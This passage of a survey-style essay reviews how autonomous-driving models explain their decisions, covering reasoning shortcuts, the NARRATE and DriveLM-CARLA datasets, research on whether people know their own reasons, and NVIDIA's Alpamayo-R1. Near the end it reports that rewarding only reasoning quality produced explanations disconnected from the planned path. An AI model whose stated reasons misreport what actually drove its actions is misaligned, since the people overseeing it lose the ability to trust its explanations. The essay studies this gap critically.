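All three networks choose the right action every time, so they have the same training loss on actions, and nothing in the training favors the intended one. More scenes of these kinds would not help, because the rule treats "pedestrian" and "red light" alike. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) states more generally that a set of rules is safe if only one assignment of concepts satisfies it, and that shortcuts arise where the rules are symmetrical.

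In these systems, a rule computes the action from the concepts, so if the network reports "red light" and the car stops, the internal signal with that name did cause the stop. The explanation is faithful to the program but can still be wrong about the street, because the signal may respond to something other than what its name describes. For example, a passenger might hear "because the light is red" when the light isn't red and a pedestrian is crossing.

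The confusion can be harmless until somebody uses the concepts for another purpose. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* describes a hypothetical autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, it will keep driving toward them.

In practice, a model that predicts actions well may not predict the reasons for them as well. Xu and colleagues trained a network jointly on annotators' labels for the actions and reasons in BDD-OIA, and it predicted the actions far better than the reasons.

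### What concept labels repair

Direct supervision trains the network on the correct concepts as well as the correct action. If a pedestrian is crossing and the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01 and "red light" 0.99, each error adds 4.61 nats to the loss, even though the action loss is still close to zero. The concept labels therefore tie each concept to its intended meaning, which the actions alone cannot do.

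A few labels may do much to reduce shortcuts. *Right for the Right Reasons* ties concepts to labeled examples, or prototypes. It used a single labeled image for each concept class in two artificial tests, and it reports that the method also reduces shortcuts on BDD-OIA. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* lists another remedy, training on several tasks at once, which helps if the tasks treat the confused concepts differently. The ambulance's rule would help because it treats pedestrians and red lights differently. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) leaves the shortcut in place but lowers the network's confidence in the affected concepts, so that users know not to trust them.

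*VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes BDD-OIA's reasons as often vague or inaccurate. In its example, the workers' reason is "traffic light is green", but the image shows no traffic light. The workers may have seen one earlier in the clip, but a network that receives only the last frame is rewarded in training for naming a light that isn't in its input.

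### Real objects that had no effect

None of these experiments tests whether a correctly named object affected a driving decision. Most of the models in DriveBench don't drive, and Xie and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to models that plan a path. The captioning models trained on DRAMA describe hazards in clips where a human driver braked. In the rule-based systems, the concepts determine the action, but the network may detect "red light" from the stopped cars that usually appear with it.

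The more of its rationale a model can produce without the image, the less the rationale can vary with whatever in the image changed the action. Suppose a model writes "because the light is red" at most stops, whatever the camera shows. The light will be red at many of those stops, so the rationale will pass any check against the scene. But it will identify what the controller responded to only by luck, because the model would have written the same sentence if the controller had responded to the car ahead.

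Even good results on these tests would not show that a model's explanation gives the real reason for its driving. A model could fail completely with black images, draw a perfect box around the traffic light and never confuse it with a pedestrian, while its controller braked only for the car ahead. Manalu and colleagues came closer to testing this when they erased objects from the camera images and checked the path as well as the words.

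## Reasons collected in other ways

Some of these failures begin with the training text, which was written by onlookers who had to guess why a driver braked. Researchers have instead asked the drivers themselves, let a program with known rules do the driving, or restricted annotators to what was visible before the car reacted. In each case, a student network learns to copy a teacher's driving along with an explanation of it.

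### Asking the driver

For NARRATE, Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues had 35 people each drive a set 14.5-kilometer route in Brisbane, Australia, for about 40 minutes. They had an average of 23 years of driving experience. Five were licensed driving instructors, whereas the BDD-X workers only imagined themselves in that role.

A researcher sat next to the driver and an engineer sat behind. In 804 events, the driver commented without being asked. In another 385, the researcher asked for an explanation once the maneuver was over and it was safe to talk. The engineer set aside the other 861 events because talking about them on the road would have been unsafe or impractical.

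After the drive, participants watched replays of the events set aside and of those whose first explanation the engineer had judged not detailed enough. Each 15-second replay showed four camera views and began about ten seconds before the maneuver. The interviewer could ask what the driver had done, why, what they had noticed, and what else could have happened. If the driver had not done something expected, such as stopping, the interviewer asked why not. These omitted maneuvers make up 9.0 percent of the events, so NARRATE includes cases in which a driver could have reacted but didn't, which DRAMA's braking filter removes.

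Of the 2,050 events, 1,273 have an explanation from the car and 1,110 have one from the interview, including 333 with both. The interview explanations are longer, averaging 24.3 words against 15.6 for those from the car. They also contain more words that reconstruct the scene, while those from the car contain more words about position and control.

Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues attribute the extra length to time for reflection. That is plausible, but the two sets cover different events. About three quarters of the interview explanations concern events that the engineer had set aside, which were presumably busier, and drivers will say more when asked up to four questions than when asked one. Comparing the two explanations for the 333 events that have both would be fairer and could show whether drivers give the same reason twice, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. Most of these events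 are also unusual, because the driver explained them again only after a first answer that lacked detail.

### What drivers add

Drivers know things that an onlooker has to infer, such as where they are going. In 372 of NARRATE's events (18.1 percent), the driver changed lanes to prepare for a later part of the route. This share is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary traffic, though, because every driver followed the same route on a navigation display.

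Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues also labeled which parts of situational awareness each explanation expresses, using a standard division into perceiving something, understanding what it means for the driving, and anticipating what may happen. In their example, a driver sees the light turning amber, realizes he has to slow down, and worries that the car close behind may not stop in time. A BDD-X worker would have seen the light but not the car behind, because the camera faced forward.

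About 70 percent of the explanations anticipate something (69.1 percent of those from the car and 70.2 percent of those from the interview). The figure depends heavily on who labeled them. Three annotators labeled the same sample of 303 explanations and found anticipation in 71.9, 59.7 and 13.2 percent of them. The researchers concluded that the third annotator had understood the category differently, and excluded those labels when settling disagreements about anticipation. The first annotator alone labeled the other 85 percent of the events. The first two agreed well with each other, so under their broad reading most drivers probably mention what might happen, though few do under the third annotator's reading.

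An anticipated event, unlike the later events cited in some older labels, can also be a controller's reason, because a person at the curb is visible before stepping out. Drivers also explain events with hindsight, since they usually know the outcome already and the replay shows it to them again.

### Generating drivers' explanations

Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues trained several language models to write the drivers' explanations. The models received a label for the action, a label for the type of situation, and the car's speed and acceleration, but no images. The best model, T5-base, scored 0.036 on BLEU-4. An explanation taken at random from another event scored 0.010, and one taken from an event with the same action and type of situation scored 0.019.

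The situation labels should have made the task easier. Annotators could read the driver's explanation when assigning the labels, so one such as "traffic-signal compliance" may already contain part of the reason. The generated reasons may still be correct despite their low scores because, as Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues point out, people can explain one event in many valid ways.

BERTScore, which compares meanings, has the opposite problem. T5-base scored 0.895, but a random explanation of some other event scored 0.872. Phi-3-mini, a general-purpose model not trained on NARRATE, scored only 0.815 when explaining the correct event. The random explanation scored higher than Phi-3-mini's, probably because it came from a real driver and sounds like something a driver would say. Neither score reliably shows whether a generator has found the driver's reason.

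None of these generators drives a car, so their sentences explain only what a person in Brisbane did.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Asking drivers for their reasons helps only if they know why they acted. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often don't. In one of their experiments, 52 passersby said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

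Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own behavior by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such behavior, rather than by remembering how they decided. Much of the answer comes from their culture. One example they give of a culturally supplied reason is "I came to a stop because the light started to change." They don't regard such reasons as generally false. A driver who stops at a red light is usually right to cite the light, but on their account would cite it even when something else caused the stop.

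If that is correct, an onlooker should explain a person's behavior about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Wilson describe a test of this by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file and rated her in four ways. The researchers varied five features of the file, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, to measure how much each one affected the ratings. The women then estimated these effects. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how each feature would affect such ratings.

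| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with onlookers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers' reports resembled the onlookers' guesses for every rating but were accurate only for intelligence, where it is common knowledge which factors should matter. The onlookers were just as accurate for intelligence (0.98).

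The experiment provides weaker evidence than the table suggests. Each correlation compares averages for only five features. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of this experiment found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

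Nisbett and Wilson list several limits of their own work. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. A feature that doubled the frequency of a response may not have been its main cause, so people who named another cause could have been right.

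Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 percent of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26 percent in total. The rest of the time, they usually explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. Others fitted only the face the participant had originally picked, so the real choice sometimes still influenced the explanation.

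*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this "choice blindness" as a way to resume Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists constantly cite but had not continued as a research program. It shows that a driver's confident, detailed answer in a replay interview isn't good evidence that the reason is true, but not how often drivers get their reasons wrong. Nobody swapped the drivers' replays, and someone who brakes for a pedestrian is less likely to be confused about the reason than someone who prefers one stranger's face to another's.

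The timing of a report may matter more for driving. *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as typical of the polarized debate over introspection. Ericsson and Simon defended reports in which people voice their thoughts during a task, but were more cautious about explanations given afterward, when people may have forgotten or invented part of what happened. By that standard, the remarks that NARRATE's drivers made unprompted in 804 events are the most trustworthy, and the interviews are the least. Nisbett and Wilson also allow that people may give better reports when they are paying attention to their thinking as it happens.

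Even on the pessimistic view, drivers have an advantage over onlookers because they know private facts. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may be guessing at the cause like anyone else, but he can at least check that his worst enemies weren't there. Similarly, a driver knows that she needs the next exit or that the brakes feel soft. Comparing the drivers' reasons in NARRATE with the reasons onlookers give for the same clips would show how much these private facts add.

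### When a program is the driver

The simulated part of DriveLM, called DriveLM-CARLA after its simulator, avoids the problem of memory. The driver is PDM-Lite, the rule-based program whose record Sima and colleagues turn into text. PDM-Lite reads the state of the road directly from the simulator. It sets its speed in response to the vehicle ahead, a pedestrian, a stop sign or a traffic light, using the Intelligent Driver Model. In its common form, this model sets the car's acceleration to

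A × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (g* / g)²]

where A is the maximum acceleration, v is the current speed, v₀ is the desired speed, g is the gap to whatever is ahead, and g* is the gap the car should have at this speed. On an empty road the last term disappears, and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. If g is smaller than g*, the result is negative and the car brakes.

In the red-light scene, suppose the car is traveling at half its desired speed, g* is 20 meters, the stopped car is 10 meters away and the stop line is 16. The formula gives −3.06 A for the stopped car and −0.63 A for the light. A program that uses the lower value brakes for the stopped car. Without that car, it would still brake for the light, but more gently. Even though the cause is fully known, someone still has to decide whether the explanation should name the car, the light or both.

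Sima and colleagues record the simulated drives four times a second and pick key frames where PDM-Lite's decision changes, for instance from accelerating to braking. Software then fills in handwritten sentence templates to produce about 1.6 million question-answer pairs for 64,285 frames. Researchers can check a reason that cites a car by deleting that car from the simulation and running PDM-Lite again.

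A program can drive poorly even when the reasons for its actions are known. PDM-Lite achieved a driving score of 44 percent on the simulator's official validation routes, far better than the 2 percent of an earlier rule-based program. But a model that imitates PDM-Lite perfectly will still copy many mistakes, along with true explanations of them.

### Why the student may still use other cues

A student that learns from PDM-Lite gets camera images instead of the simulator's data, so it can't apply the same rules directly. It has to find something in the images that predicts what PDM-Lite will do. Suppose PDM-Lite stops for a red light in 1,000 training frames, and in 960 of them a car has also stopped ahead. A student that brakes only for stopped cars gets the action wrong in just 40 of those frames, and the sentence loss does nothing to correct its reliance on stopped cars.

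To discourage this shortcut, researchers can have the simulator produce as many red lights with an empty road ahead as they want, whereas in recorded traffic they have to wait for such scenes to occur. But they can separate only the cues they have thought of. A student could also learn to recognize particular intersections where PDM-Lite often stops, and new red lights at the same intersections would not reveal this.

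Once the student drives by itself, it will sometimes act differently from PDM-Lite. If a shadow makes it stop where PDM-Lite would have kept going, none of PDM-Lite's rules explains the stop. But the student has learned to write only the kinds of reasons based on those rules, so it will probably give one of them.

### Allowing only past evidence

The labels for Alpamayo-R1, a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, address the problem of hindsight in annotators' explanations. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticizes earlier datasets because annotators who see a whole clip can cite events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. The paper calls this "causal confusion", a term de Haan and colleagues use for a controller that responds to the wrong cue. The paper also criticizes earlier datasets for vague advice to be cautious and for superficial reasons such as sunny weather or wide roads.

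Its own labels, called chains of causation, link one driving decision to the evidence for it. Each labeled sample has two seconds of past video and six seconds of future video. The dividing line, or keyframe, is usually half a second before the car starts to react. Human annotators work in two stages:

1. They watch only the past two seconds and list whatever could affect the decision, such as a traffic light, a pedestrian or a lane marking.
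2. They watch all eight seconds, discard unsafe or illegal driving, and choose the first decision after the keyframe from a fixed list. Then they write a reason using only evidence from the first stage, plus the route or traffic rules where relevant.

A second annotator checks every label, and auditors recheck 10 to 20 percent of them. If nothing in the first stage explains the decision, the annotator can mark the cause as unobserved, an option most older datasets lacked.

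People write only about a tenth of the labels. For the rest, software finds moments when the car's motion changes, and OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the decision and its reasons. GPT-5 also receives the future video and the car's path. The labeling tool separates past from future for human annotators, but GPT-5 relies on a prompt that tells it to take causes only from the first two seconds.

The procedure removes future events from the reasons, but annotators still choose the relevant evidence after seeing the car's decision. An annotator who knows that the car is about to brake will look through the list for a reason to brake. However, in some clips the car doesn't yield to a pedestrian who wants to cross, which helps to show when a pedestrian isn't a reason to stop.

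Under one of the checking rules, annotators should prefer the immediate cause. In the red-light scene, they should therefore name the stopped car ahead and treat the red light as background if the recording car is not first in line. The rule makes labels more consistent, but it is a convention about wording, and the label it favors is false for a controller that responds only to the light. If NVIDIA had chosen the opposite rule, the same clip would be labeled with the red light instead, with no change in the driver or the trained model.

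### What the new labels improved

The researchers evaluated the labels by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about decisions, causes and the links between them on 2,000 samples. The labels scored 132.8 percent higher on cause and effect than free-form explanations did. GPT-5 also wrote labels of this kind, so it may favor them, though its judgments matched people's in 92 percent of cases. Those people judged a human driver's reasons from video, as in the older datasets.

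The labels also seem to improve driving. The researchers had a small version of the model propose six paths per scene and measured how far the best one was, on average, from the human driver's path over six seconds. In difficult scenes, the error was 0.994 meters for a model trained only on paths, 0.928 meters for one that wrote only its basic maneuvers, such as "gentle decelerate", and 0.868 meters for one that wrote a chain of causation first. Naming maneuvers alone therefore gave about half of the improvement. In ordinary scenes the gains were smaller, and naming maneuvers sometimes increased the error.

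In 75 simulated scenarios, the model with reasons left the road in 11 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for the model without. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent, a difference of less than one scenario that the paper describes as a 25 percent reduction.

Better driving doesn't show that the model acted on the reasons it gave. The next stage of training gives direct evidence that a model's actions can differ from its reasoning. In that stage, another AI model scored how well the reasoning agreed with the label, from 0 to 5, and the researchers rewarded agreement. They also measured how often the maneuver described in the text matched the planned path.

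| Training | Grade for reasoning | Maneuver matches path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| with a reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| with rewards for reasoning and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

Rewarding only the reasoning made the text much better by the judge's standard, but the path followed the text less often. Close encounters fell from 6.9 to 5.8 percent, so the driving didn't get worse in every respect. *Alpamayo-R1* concludes that optimizing only for good reasoning can produce fluent explanations that are disconnected from the action.

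The second reward largely fixed the mismatch, but it checks only whether the maneuver in the text matches the path, so giving a false cause doesn't lower the reward. The score of 0.85 also covers all maneuvers, including common ones such as staying in lane, which may be why Manalu and colleagues found much poorer agreement when they looked only at moves to the left or right.

### How the student can bypass its reason

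*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) objects that people write Alpamayo's training explanations after the fact, based on observed behavior and not on the model's internal process. Training on them is therefore no direct evidence that the model's reasoning influences its decisions. Nor is training on the reasons from Brisbane's drivers or from PDM-Lite. Each of these sources explains the teacher's action better than an onlooker's guess would, but none of them shows why the student model acts as it does.

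Alpamayo's design allows the student to act on information other than the written reason. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part that plans the path also has access to everything else the language model has processed, including the camera images and the car's past motion.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* describes what it would take to rule this out. The action has to come through the reasoning and not alongside it. With x for the scene, c for the written reasoning and a for the action, the final step would have to satisfy

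p(a | c, x) = p(a | c)

so that once the reasoning is fixed, the scene makes no further difference. A planner that received only the text would meet this condition, but it would drive badly. Alpamayo-R1's reasoning is about 40 tokens long, a few dozen words at most, which is enough to say that the car should stop for a red light but not to describe the exact curve of the lane or the distance to the stop line. The planner needs the images for that, and the same images show it the car ahead.
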